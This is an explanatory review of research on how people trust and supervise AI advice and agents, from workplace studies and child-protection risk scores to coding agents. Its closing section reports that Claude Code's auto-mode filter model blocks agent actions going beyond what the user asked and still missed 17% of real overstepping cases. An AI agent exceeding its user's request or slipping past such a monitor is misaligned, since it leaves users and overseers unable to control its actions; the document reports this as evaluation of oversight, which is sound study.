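One group saw the advice as GPT-4o had written it. For a second group, the researchers added a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third, they highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability, using red for those below about 37% and pink for those between about 37% and 61%. The fourth group saw an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

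These are the results for the LSAT questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice:

| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Without a stated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

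All three changes reduced overreliance. Highlighting did so largely by making people reject more advice overall. They rejected 18 percentage points more of the wrong advice, but also 14 points more of the right advice. The first figure overstates the benefit, because rejecting wrong advice improves someone's score only if their own answer was right, and participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time. None of the changes made a significant difference to the final number of correct answers.

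Highlighting may have failed because it marked uncertainty about which word to use, which can differ from uncertainty about the facts. A language model can give "large" and "big" similar probabilities even when there is little uncertainty about the fact it is reporting, and it can give a high probability to every word of a false statement. Participants knew that red meant "uncertain" but not how the researchers had chosen which words to highlight. They also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate, less helpful and less likely to make them confident than the unchanged advice.

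The disclaimer was the only change that seemed to make people better at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. A real effect would be surprising, because the same sentence appeared with every answer and gave no clue about which answers were wrong. It may have made people read more carefully, but luck is at least as likely an explanation. Bo and colleagues' main measure was the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. Of twelve comparisons of this ratio, only the disclaimer's result on the LSAT questions was significant (p = 0.04), and one such result in twelve would not be unusual if none of the designs worked. The disclaimer had no significant effect on the ratio when people estimated the contents of the jars.

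The ratio also favours people who rarely follow advice. Someone who followed 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice would score 2, higher than any group in the experiment.

With the jars, leaving out the answer meant people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many didn't. The share who moved at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when it was good and from 85% to 57% when it was bad. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on this advice as on the unchanged version, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. As Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict, people stop using help when it takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

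None of the designs reliably made people better at recognizing when they had misjudged the advice. Across all the groups, participants' confidence in their LSAT answers rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. Only the disclaimer seemed to help, by making people less confident after following wrong advice than after following right advice.

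The experiment lasted about ten minutes, and participants had to answer before seeing the advice, which itself forces reflection. Office workers may well ask the chatbot first, and they will see the same disclaimer thousands of times. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing it, as hospital staff do with alarms that keep going off for no reason. The same could happen with the approval prompts of AI agents. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the disclaimer or showing it only when errors are especially likely, but the second option requires a fairly good way to predict which answers are likely to be wrong.

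## What happens to trust when AI enters a workplace?

Most experiments on AI advice put one person in front of a screen for a few minutes. At work, that person may also have a manager who counts how often she disagrees with the system, colleagues who depend on her results and a queue of other cases. Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes many of the consequences of such conditions. She studied offices and factories that had recently moved to computers, including three paper mills, a bank and an insurance company.

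### From the mill floor to the control room

Operators at the pulp mills had learned over years to judge the pulp by sight and touch. After the mills brought in computers, the operators sat in a control room and had to trust figures on a screen. Woudhuysen's *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, a review of the book, describes a "crisis of trust" in which operators wondered what the symbols meant and what pressing a button really did. They used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they had once walked, and tried to form mental pictures. One engineer explained that an operator who saw a dash on the screen had to connect it with a large room full of pulp.

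Some operators came to depend on a computer they didn't trust, according to *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor. They had no other way to run the mill, so their reliance showed very little about what they thought of the computer. The review also describes operators who relied on it so completely that they couldn't recognise a problem on the floor unless it appeared on their screens.

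People could also shift responsibility to the computer. One person Zuboff interviewed reasoned that anyone who followed the computer's instructions could say "the computer is responsible, not me". Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, describes a cycle in Zuboff's book that helps explain this attitude. Managers limit workers' discretion, workers withdraw because they feel they have none, and the cycle repeats. Zuboff thought companies could avoid this. Computers record data about work as well as automating it, and she called this recording "informating". Workers could use these data to understand the whole process if managers were willing to teach them, but managers were often more concerned with protecting their own authority.

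Woudhuysen objects that Zuboff's evidence is highly contradictory. Some of the contradiction probably reflects real differences between jobs, since the same technology made some duller and others more interesting. Zuboff's interviews are good evidence of how workers lose or gain trust in a screen, but they can't show how often each happens.

### Radiologists who disagreed with the AI

Thirty years later, doctors faced a similar problem. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours there over ten months and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses.

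Each department had its own AI tool, for lung cancer, breast cancer or children's bone age. Published tests had found all three tools roughly as good as specialists, and none of the tools gave reasons for its results. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result, much as in the forced-reflection designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. In all three departments, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's opinion more often than not, which left the radiologists less certain than before.

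Only the lung specialists regularly investigated their disagreements with the AI. A CT scan is a stack of detailed images, so when the AI marked a spot they had passed over, they could zoom in, scroll through the neighbouring images, change the contrast and compare earlier scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another put a case aside when the AI results failed to load, called a technician, and reluctantly finished her report without them.

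The breast specialists each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on most of them. Their AI tool often marked harmless tissue they had already considered, and they usually dismissed the marks after a quick look. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. They also tended to ignore the AI when it didn't mark a spot that worried them, because they weren't willing to cancel a biopsy based on its output.

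Judging bone age is easier. A radiologist compares an X-ray of a child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. But the AI gave results such as "11 years 8 months", and the doctors couldn't see how anyone could be so precise. When they disagreed with it, all they could do was look at the same X-ray and textbook again, and they rarely changed their minds.

Lebovitz and colleagues found that general attitudes to AI were positive in all three departments and did not differ significantly between them. The bone specialists had been particularly keen to try their tool. A questionnaire about trust in AI might therefore have missed the difference in how the departments used it. The lung specialists had a way of checking each mark and were willing to spend time on it. The tool offered no explanation, but the radiologists could verify its results against the scan, so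 Fok and Weld's rule that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer seems to apply here too.

With only three departments to compare, it is hard to say which circumstance mattered most. The breast specialists, for example, had both less time and less detailed images than the lung specialists. Lebovitz and colleagues also suggest that doctors work harder to understand a tool if it reduces their uncertainty, and the bone specialists had been fairly sure of their answers before they saw the AI's conflicting results.

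The study also doesn't show that ignoring the AI harmed patients. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back for more images because of a spot the AI hadn't marked, and a colleague judged the spot harmless. Following the AI might have spared her a second visit, but without long-term records nobody could say how often following it would also have meant missing a cancer. Lebovitz and colleagues compare the second and third departments' use of AI to automation, since doctors there accepted or ignored results without much thought. That comparison seems wrong for most of the episodes they report, because a doctor who ignores a tool has made the diagnosis herself, and the hospital has paid for software that takes up her time.

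The AI took up time even on easy cases. The radiologists consulted a colleague only when they were in serious doubt, but the AI gave an opinion on every scan, and they had to respond somehow whenever they disagreed with it.

The tools have improved since then. Knowable Magazine describes radiologists as working with AI that matches or exceeds their performance, although the number of radiologists is still growing. Hospitals haven't settled how the two should work together. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar says the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and Eric Topol want AI and radiologists to do separate parts of the job, which would mean doctors have to reconcile their own opinion with the AI's on fewer scans.

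### Child-protection staff and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns hundreds of items from public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

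A fault in the tool's database queries made some of its inputs come back as zero, so for some time it showed wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done up to the end of 2017. Creating these conditions in an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant showing staff false risk scores for real children.

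Staff paid attention to the tool. They still investigated about 45% of cases overall, but among the cases that should have been labelled mandatory according to the corrected calculation, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. They didn't follow it blindly, though. They investigated 66% of all the cases it labelled mandatory, compared with 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake.

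Staff did better at noticing scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, staff investigated almost 60% of cases, compared with around 30% of other cases with scores in that range. After the investigations, the agency offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. This suggests that staff had recognised families in difficulty, rather than agreeing with the corrected score by chance.

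Still, they investigated more than half of the cases with a mistaken label. Some of these families may have needed a visit anyway, because De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a label as mistaken if it differed from the corrected calculation, whatever was happening in the home. The fault was also fairly easy to work around. Staff had heard the call and could look up the correct records, so they could notice that a family with a long history had a surprisingly low score. They might have found it much harder to spot a bad prediction based on correct records.

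De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that staff caught the errors by checking other information, but the researchers had only records of decisions. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the office after it had used the tool for about five years. They spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners (the staff who take calls) and four supervisors.

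### What the screeners knew

The screeners built a story about each family, often from details the tool could not use. In one case, the score seemed high because the records included a father with a troubling history, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had raised concerns about a relative staying with the family.

Screeners also considered why someone was calling. The tool treats repeated reports as a sign of danger, but parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly. A screener can recognise this from the call, but the score still rises with each report. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) summarises related research in which screeners' decisions showed smaller racial disparities than the tool's scores. One worker dismissed a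 prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the current situation.

The county had deliberately told staff little about how the tool worked because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work it out themselves by betting on scores, arguing about surprising ones, and sometimes running the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. They got much of it right, including the effects of repeated reports and of younger children. But they believed that more people in a case always meant a higher score, when a larger number of children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, and experiences like this made some staff distrust the tool altogether.

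Some of the screeners' disagreement with the tool was about what it should predict. It estimated what might happen to a child over two years, but many screeners thought their job was to decide whether the child was safe now. A screener could believe that a score of 19 was accurate and still think it didn't justify sending an investigator over a report that a teenager had been skipping school.

### Agreeing without trusting

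Staff sometimes followed scores they thought were wrong. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Nobody knew of a fixed limit on overrides, but some felt they had exceeded one in certain months. A supervisor described helping a screener decide what to do about a high score when the allegation was minor, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department that runs the hotline, says screeners "always maintain the discretion" to weigh the score against other information. Both accounts may be accurate, since screeners can have this discretion and still be nervous about using it.

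Staff who overrode a mandatory label also had to write an explanation. The designers had hoped this would make staff reflect and would reveal errors. Staff found it tedious, and several who reported errors got replies explaining why the score was right. Some gave up and thought they now disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had stopped expecting their objections to change anything.

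If they were right, they had come to rely on the tool more without trusting it more. A researcher who saw only their decisions could easily have mistaken this for growing trust. De-Arteaga and colleagues' encouraging results come from the tool's first 17 months, so they may not describe what happened later. The staff in that study had learned to assess cases without a score, but by the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without one.

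Accountability doesn't have to work this way. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, cite an experiment from 2000 in which people who were explicitly accountable for accuracy checked more and made fewer errors with an automated aid. They were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without seeking or weighing other evidence. The screeners in Allegheny County felt accountable for agreeing with the tool, which gave them a reason to check less. (Whether a legal duty to review decisions makes people better reviewers is a separate question.)

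### A trial that measured harm to children

The strongest evidence that staff and a score can work well together comes from a different American county, where staff had more freedom. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk of a child going into foster care. They did not have to look at the score or investigate because of it. They consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

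Grimon and Mills then linked the cases to hospital records. When the teams had access to the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. Hospital admissions are an imperfect measure of abuse, but they don't depend on the judgement of the agency using the tool.

Teams with the score got better at choosing to investigate the children who were being harmed. They didn't do this by copying the score, since they investigated high-scoring children no more often than teams without it. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they talked more about what had changed and whether a visit would help. A single screener who must justify every disagreement with the score has less opportunity for such discussion.

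Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone, which would be complementarity. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the law and practical obstacles ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone, and they had to calculate how it would have performed. The trial can't show how much the group discussion contributed, because no one used the score without the discussion.

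### When the AI corrects the expert

The families in these cases never saw the score. In other jobs, a client may watch an AI system correct the professional advising her. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants played students choosing courses with an academic adviser. They saw the conversation as a series of screenshots and could not check the adviser's guidance.

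In half of the versions, the student picked a course that broke the rules and the adviser didn't notice at first. Sometimes the adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book. In other versions, the adviser asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or the assistant was monitoring the conversation and raised the problem itself. Every participant got a valid schedule in the end.

Participants who saw the adviser make a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use them again. They also rated the adviser lower for honesty and goodwill, although the mistake was only an oversight. Participants did not trust the AI more when it caught a mistake than when there was no mistake to catch. It also made no significant difference whether the adviser had called on the AI or the AI had stepped in unasked.

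Kim and colleagues suggest that clients continue to hold the human adviser responsible. That is plausible, but they didn't ask participants who was responsible. Participants may instead have expected the software to know the course rules but been surprised by the adviser's mistake, which therefore changed their opinions more. The AI in the experiment was always right, and testing one that raised a false alarm would help separate these explanations. The sample was also too small to rule out modest effects of how the AI was involved.

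An adviser who reads these results has some reason to run the AI check before the client arrives. The client would get the same schedule and think better of the adviser, but would know less about how good the adviser is without AI help.

### Admitting to AI use

Colleagues also judge each other for using AI. In 2025, Reif, Larrick and Soll reported four experiments showing that people expected others to think less of them for using AI at work, and that others did. Participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than employees who got help from other sources. In a simulated hiring task, managers who rarely used AI were less inclined to choose a candidate who used it often, but managers who used it a lot did not share this reluctance. The penalty was smaller when AI clearly suited the job.

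In the same year, Schilke and Reimann reported 13 experiments showing that people who disclose their use of AI lose trust compared with people who say nothing, but lose even more if somebody else exposes them. Whether keeping quiet preserves more trust therefore depends on the risk of discovery. Suppose the analyst would lose two points of her director's trust by admitting to AI use and three by being found out. On average, she keeps more trust by staying quiet as long as the chance of discovery is below two-thirds. A company that wants its staff to be open about AI has to change one of these numbers, and a rule requiring disclosure doesn't by itself reduce the trust that employees lose by disclosing.

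The director has a reason to care who wrote the summary. If he thinks the analyst wrote it herself, he will assume that she read the contract. He will trust the document because he trusts her, and he may skip a check he would have made if he had known where it came from.

### Workslop

A polished report used to be some evidence that its author had spent time on the subject. It is weaker evidence now, because people can use AI to produce a finished-looking document without understanding it. In 2025, researchers from BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab popularised the term "workslop" for AI-made work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The sender saves time, but the recipient has to find out what is wrong and often redo the work.

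In a survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers, 40 per cent said they had received workslop, AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance, in the previous month. Respondents estimated that each instance took nearly two hours to deal with, and 42 per cent thought the sender less trustworthy afterwards.

These figures are rough. Recipients had to guess whether a colleague had used AI and to remember how long the repairs took. Because the definition covers only bad work, it is also hardly surprising that people thought worse of whoever sent it, and the survey can't show whether they would have been kinder about equally bad work done by hand. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in problems between colleagues. The mechanism is believable all the same. If the analyst forwards a summary without reading it, she saves herself a morning, and the director either spends his own morning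 on the contract or signs it without knowing about the penalty clause. (How well people check AI work that they have commissioned themselves is another matter.)

### What workers tell surveys

The largest survey of trust and AI at work comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Fewer than half said they were willing to trust AI. Yet among employees who used AI at work, about two-thirds said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it, and 57% said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own.

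The Pew Research Center, a non-profit organisation that polled without a consulting firm as partner, found more caution in the United States. In October 2024 it asked more than 5,000 employed adults about the future of AI in the workplace, and 52% were worried while 36% were hopeful. About one in six said AI did at least some of their work, and a year later about one in five did.

Managers use AI more than the people they manage. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 33% of leaders (managers of other managers) used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 16% of employees who managed nobody. Leaders spend more of their time on email, summaries and plans, which language models handle well, while many of their staff work in shops, wards and warehouses, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that leaders trust AI more. But the people who decide how a company will use AI have often used it for different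 tasks than their staff will.

People say they care more about AI's accuracy at work than in their personal lives. Besanson and Todeschini surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries in September 2024. Among the 170 who answered both questions, 67% said it was very or extremely important for AI tools to be accurate at work, compared with 33% for their personal lives. When asked about losing AI tools, 15% said they would be significantly affected at work and 34% in their personal lives. This second comparison is shaky because the question about personal life mentioned navigation apps, which people can depend on heavily without ever using a chatbot.

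It isn't clear how far these answers describe behaviour. Almost anyone will agree that accuracy matters at work, and Besanson and Todeschini note that they didn't observe what people did. The penalty that Reif and colleagues found gives employees a reason to under-report their use of AI, even in an anonymous survey. "Evaluating" an answer could mean anything from reading it twice to looking up every source. People who never check may also be unaware of their mistakes, so if a company's staff report few AI errors, they may be working carefully or failing to notice the errors.

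Surveys can still reveal what records of decisions leave out. The hotline's records showed how often staff in Allegheny County agreed with the score, but Kawakami and colleagues had to ask staff to find out that some had agreed against their own judgement. Researchers need both kinds of evidence to find out whether people trust a tool at work, along with some idea of what happens to employees who go against it.

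## How well do people supervise AI that carries out whole tasks?

The analyst's summarising tool gave her one page to compare with one contract. Suppose her director now wants to know whether to renew with a supplier, and her company gives her an AI agent to help. The agent reads three years of contracts and invoices, decides which deliveries count as late, builds a spreadsheet and drafts a four-page recommendation. She now has to check a series of decisions instead of a single answer. If the agent used the dates on the invoices instead of the dates the goods arrived, every figure calculated from them is wrong, but the recommendation reads just as well.

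Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time will get all 20 right only 67% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Finding the bad step can also take as long as doing the work. Suppose a task would take the analyst D hours by hand and C hours to check, and the agent gets it right with probability p. If she always catches a failure and then does the task herself, delegating costs her on average

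C + (1 − p)D

hours. This is less than D only if C is less than pD. When an agent succeeds half the time, checking its work has to take less than half as long as doing it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures them by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites a METR estimate of nearly five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that progress was rapid and getting harder to measure, so newer agents can probably manage longer tasks. By the formula above, a supervisor has to check a five-hour task in under two and a half hours to save any time. Checking may take minutes if the answer is a program that has to pass a set of tests,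 but no such tests exist for the supplier report.

Agents do less well in a real research department. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that METR's benchmark greatly exaggerates what agents can do in practice. OpenAI and METR measured different jobs, so both may be right. But at a 46% success rate, the analyst would have to check a three-hour task in under 83 minutes to save any time, and catch every failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

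### A model that predicted its own label

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company supervise an AI agent through a whole task. The participants were five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. They all used the same agent, GitHub Copilot running one of Anthropic's Claude models, and thought aloud as they worked.

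The assignment came from a hiring test for data scientists. Participants had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, and to present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text. The dataset described how employees worked but, as the instructions noted, didn't record who had left. To train a model, participants had to invent a substitute for this missing label (the outcome a model learns to predict) and explain what such a model could and couldn't show.

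Left to itself, the agent tended to make up a label and then train a model to predict it from the same data that defined it. For example, it might count anyone who works late and rarely meets their manager as having left, then train a model to predict who has left using late working and meetings with managers. The model would be right more than 90% of the time because it had rediscovered the agent's own rule, but it would have learned nothing about who really leaves. Data scientists call this label leakage, and the only outward sign is a suspiciously good score.

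The circular error appeared in 11 of the 20 notebooks, or 11 of the 15 that had a trained model and so could have contained it. None of the 11 participants responsible for those notebooks noticed it. Four of them were among the eight participants whom Ma and colleagues classed as experts based on self-reported data-science experience. Only two participants spotted the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were expert data scientists.

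Some participants asked the agent to check the work. One had several agents criticise each other's work, and another asked whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both participants' notebooks contained everything the assignment called for, but also the circular error. A language model that the researchers used to propose grades for the notebooks showed the same weakness. Two human graders corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly for the soundness of the predictive model, where the language model sometimes missed the leakage.

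Careful reading didn't help much either. One designer kept reviewing the agent's output but admitted that she could not "really pick out issues". In a separate exercise without AI, all the participants reviewed a flawed analysis. Seventy per cent noticed that it wrongly left out people who hadn't adopted a piece of software, which they could tell from the text. Nobody noticed that the text treated a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, as a real negative relationship, an error they could catch only by comparing the text with the number.

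### Finishing the work or understanding it

After the session, Ma and colleagues asked participants about what they had built, for example where the label came from and which information the model used. The seven people who understood their work best had completed 30% of the notebook on average, compared with 76% for the 11 who understood it least. (The other two hadn't got far enough to answer.)

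One designer sent the agent only two messages: the full assignment, and a question about whether the result satisfied it. His notebook was complete, but he could answer none of the questions about it. A data scientist who worked through the problem in small steps could answer all of them, but finished only an eighth of the notebook. Another designer spent the 30-minute session asking the agent to explain things, built nothing, and couldn't recall the details afterwards.

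The time limit must explain some of this. Job applicants had several days for the same test, and the data scientist might well have finished with a few more hours. The first designer would also have had time to understand his notebook, but he would have had little reason to go back to it because it already looked finished. An employee who sends on a file like that without understanding it has unintentionally produced workslop.

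On average, experts answered 51% of the questions correctly and novices 22%. The experts' notebooks were slightly sounder (59% against 50%), but the novices' were about 15 percentage points more complete. Experience didn't guarantee understanding, as three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them handed the job to three agents at once, ignored their intermediate work and ran out of time before reading the result.

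Novices were also less aware of how much they delegated. Before the session, participants rated how involved they usually are when working with an agent, and the researchers later rated their actual involvement on the same five-point scale. Seven of the 12 novices had overestimated their involvement and none had underestimated it, with an average gap of about one point, compared with close to zero for experts. Some novices may have described their normal work accurately and then delegated more because this task was unfamiliar, but supervision is hardest on unfamiliar tasks.

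Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar difference in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, while other users did so in 5–7%.

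These figures need some care because a language model judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent rather than the reverse, which could itself depend on how well the session was going. Evidence of success included passing tests, saved code and the user's approval, so a session could have counted as a success if the user was pleased with a notebook and saved it, despite its circular label.

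### Trust without quality

Ma and colleagues also asked participants beforehand how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating to it. After the session, those who trusted it more were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), more satisfied with the AI (0.53) and more convinced that they had succeeded (0.45). But their notebooks were not significantly more complete or valid. A manager who judges a report by the employee's confidence in it may mostly be measuring how much the employee trusts the agent.

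With 20 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a modest link between trust and quality. Trust is also hard to separate from experience here. Experts tended to trust the agent more (a correlation of 0.51), and only one of the eight was sceptical of it, but they may have felt more confident simply because they knew the subject. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. The count of circular notebooks is more reliable than the correlations, although the researchers chose a task on which the agent was known to fail.

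In a larger survey in 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI in their jobs. People reported thinking less critically on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more critically where they had more confidence in themselves. They also reported putting less effort into finding information and solving problems, and more into verifying the AI's answers and fitting them into their work. All of this is self-reported. Thinking less about a task that AI does well can be sensible, but the survey can't show how often that was the case here.

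### Does understanding the system help?

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) expected people to supervise a system better if they knew how it worked. In *From Use to Oversight*, they asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools to write a cover letter in up to 20 minutes. An assistant offered five suggestions at a time for continuing the text, and the researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five. Half the participants had watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The rest had watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it generated its suggestions.

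The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. But they accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and the finished letters contained more errors. The letters were otherwise about equally good. Rismani and colleagues cautiously suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent than it was.

A difference in language between the groups may also explain the result. Sixteen of the 24 people in the first group were native English speakers, compared with ten of 24 in the second. The researchers found no sign that this affected who accepted the flawed suggestions, but with so few people they could easily have missed such an effect. Their pilot study of eight people had suggested the opposite result. So the experiment gives good reason to doubt that a technical explanation makes people more careful, but only weak evidence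 that it makes them careless.

The longer video explained how the assistant produced text, but it also left out the part of a mental model that a supervisor needs most, which is how often the assistant makes mistakes. Two in five suggestions would contain one. Participants noticed the mistakes anyway, and some said they avoided flawed suggestions or corrected them after accepting them, but evidently not everyone removed every mistake.

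Designers can also require people to stop and review the AI's work. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a literature-review tool that requires the user to approve the search strategy, choose the papers and validate the final report. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, rated how much they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. On a five-point scale, 22 chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3 and 19 chose 1 or 2.

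Islam and colleagues conclude that a checkpoint protects a review only if people use it to check. That is surely right, but their survey measured an attitude, so it doesn't show that the 22 would have clicked through the checkpoints without checking, or that the reports were bad enough to make their trust excessive. It does show how quickly people form such a view, since nobody had completed a literature review with the tool and seen whether its reports were reliable.

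### Feeling faster

About three-quarters of the same 63 people said the tool saved them at least a quarter of the time a literature review normally takes. They had nothing to compare their estimates with, and experienced professionals can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves them, even after weeks of work.

In the first half of 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026).

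This could happen because a developer does each task only once, so she never learns how long it would have taken the other way. Time spent waiting for an AI tool or correcting its output may also feel less like work than writing code does. The AI tools in that trial are now well out of date, but there is no reason to think people have become better at timing themselves.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. METR believes both results probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to be missing from the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had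 held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Developers' own estimates may not be a better guide, since in the first trial they were wrong by about 39 percentage points.

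Even an accurate measure of how long a task takes leaves out some of the work. Timing stops when the author considers the task finished, before the colleague who has to find the circular label has started.

### Approving one action at a time

The people in these studies mostly judged an agent's finished work or a large piece of it. Many coding agents also ask for permission while they work. Claude Code, for example, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and that over time they develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

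A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 93% of the proposed actions were harmless and useful, a perfect supervisor would accept 93% of them. The overall rate doesn't measure how well people tell good actions from bad.

Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

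That may be true of many users, but the same figures are also consistent with a fall in supervision. Experienced users interrupted 1.8 times as often per turn as new users, but if their turns contain more than 1.8 times as many actions, they interrupt less often per action. In Anthropic's later data, one message set off about five actions in novices' sessions and 12 in experts', a factor of 2.4. At those rates, new users would interrupt once in every 100 actions and experienced users once in every 133. The comparison is rough, because expertise at a task is different from experience with the product. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so the change may partly reflect who stayed. The data also can't show whether anyone interrupted at the right moment.

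Claude Code also interrupts its own work to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. This seems a better use of a person's attention than asking permission to run a routine command, though Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right points.

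Filtering is another way to reduce the number of requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user asked for. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed, and the user is told only after repeated blocks. In Anthropic's tests, the filter blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

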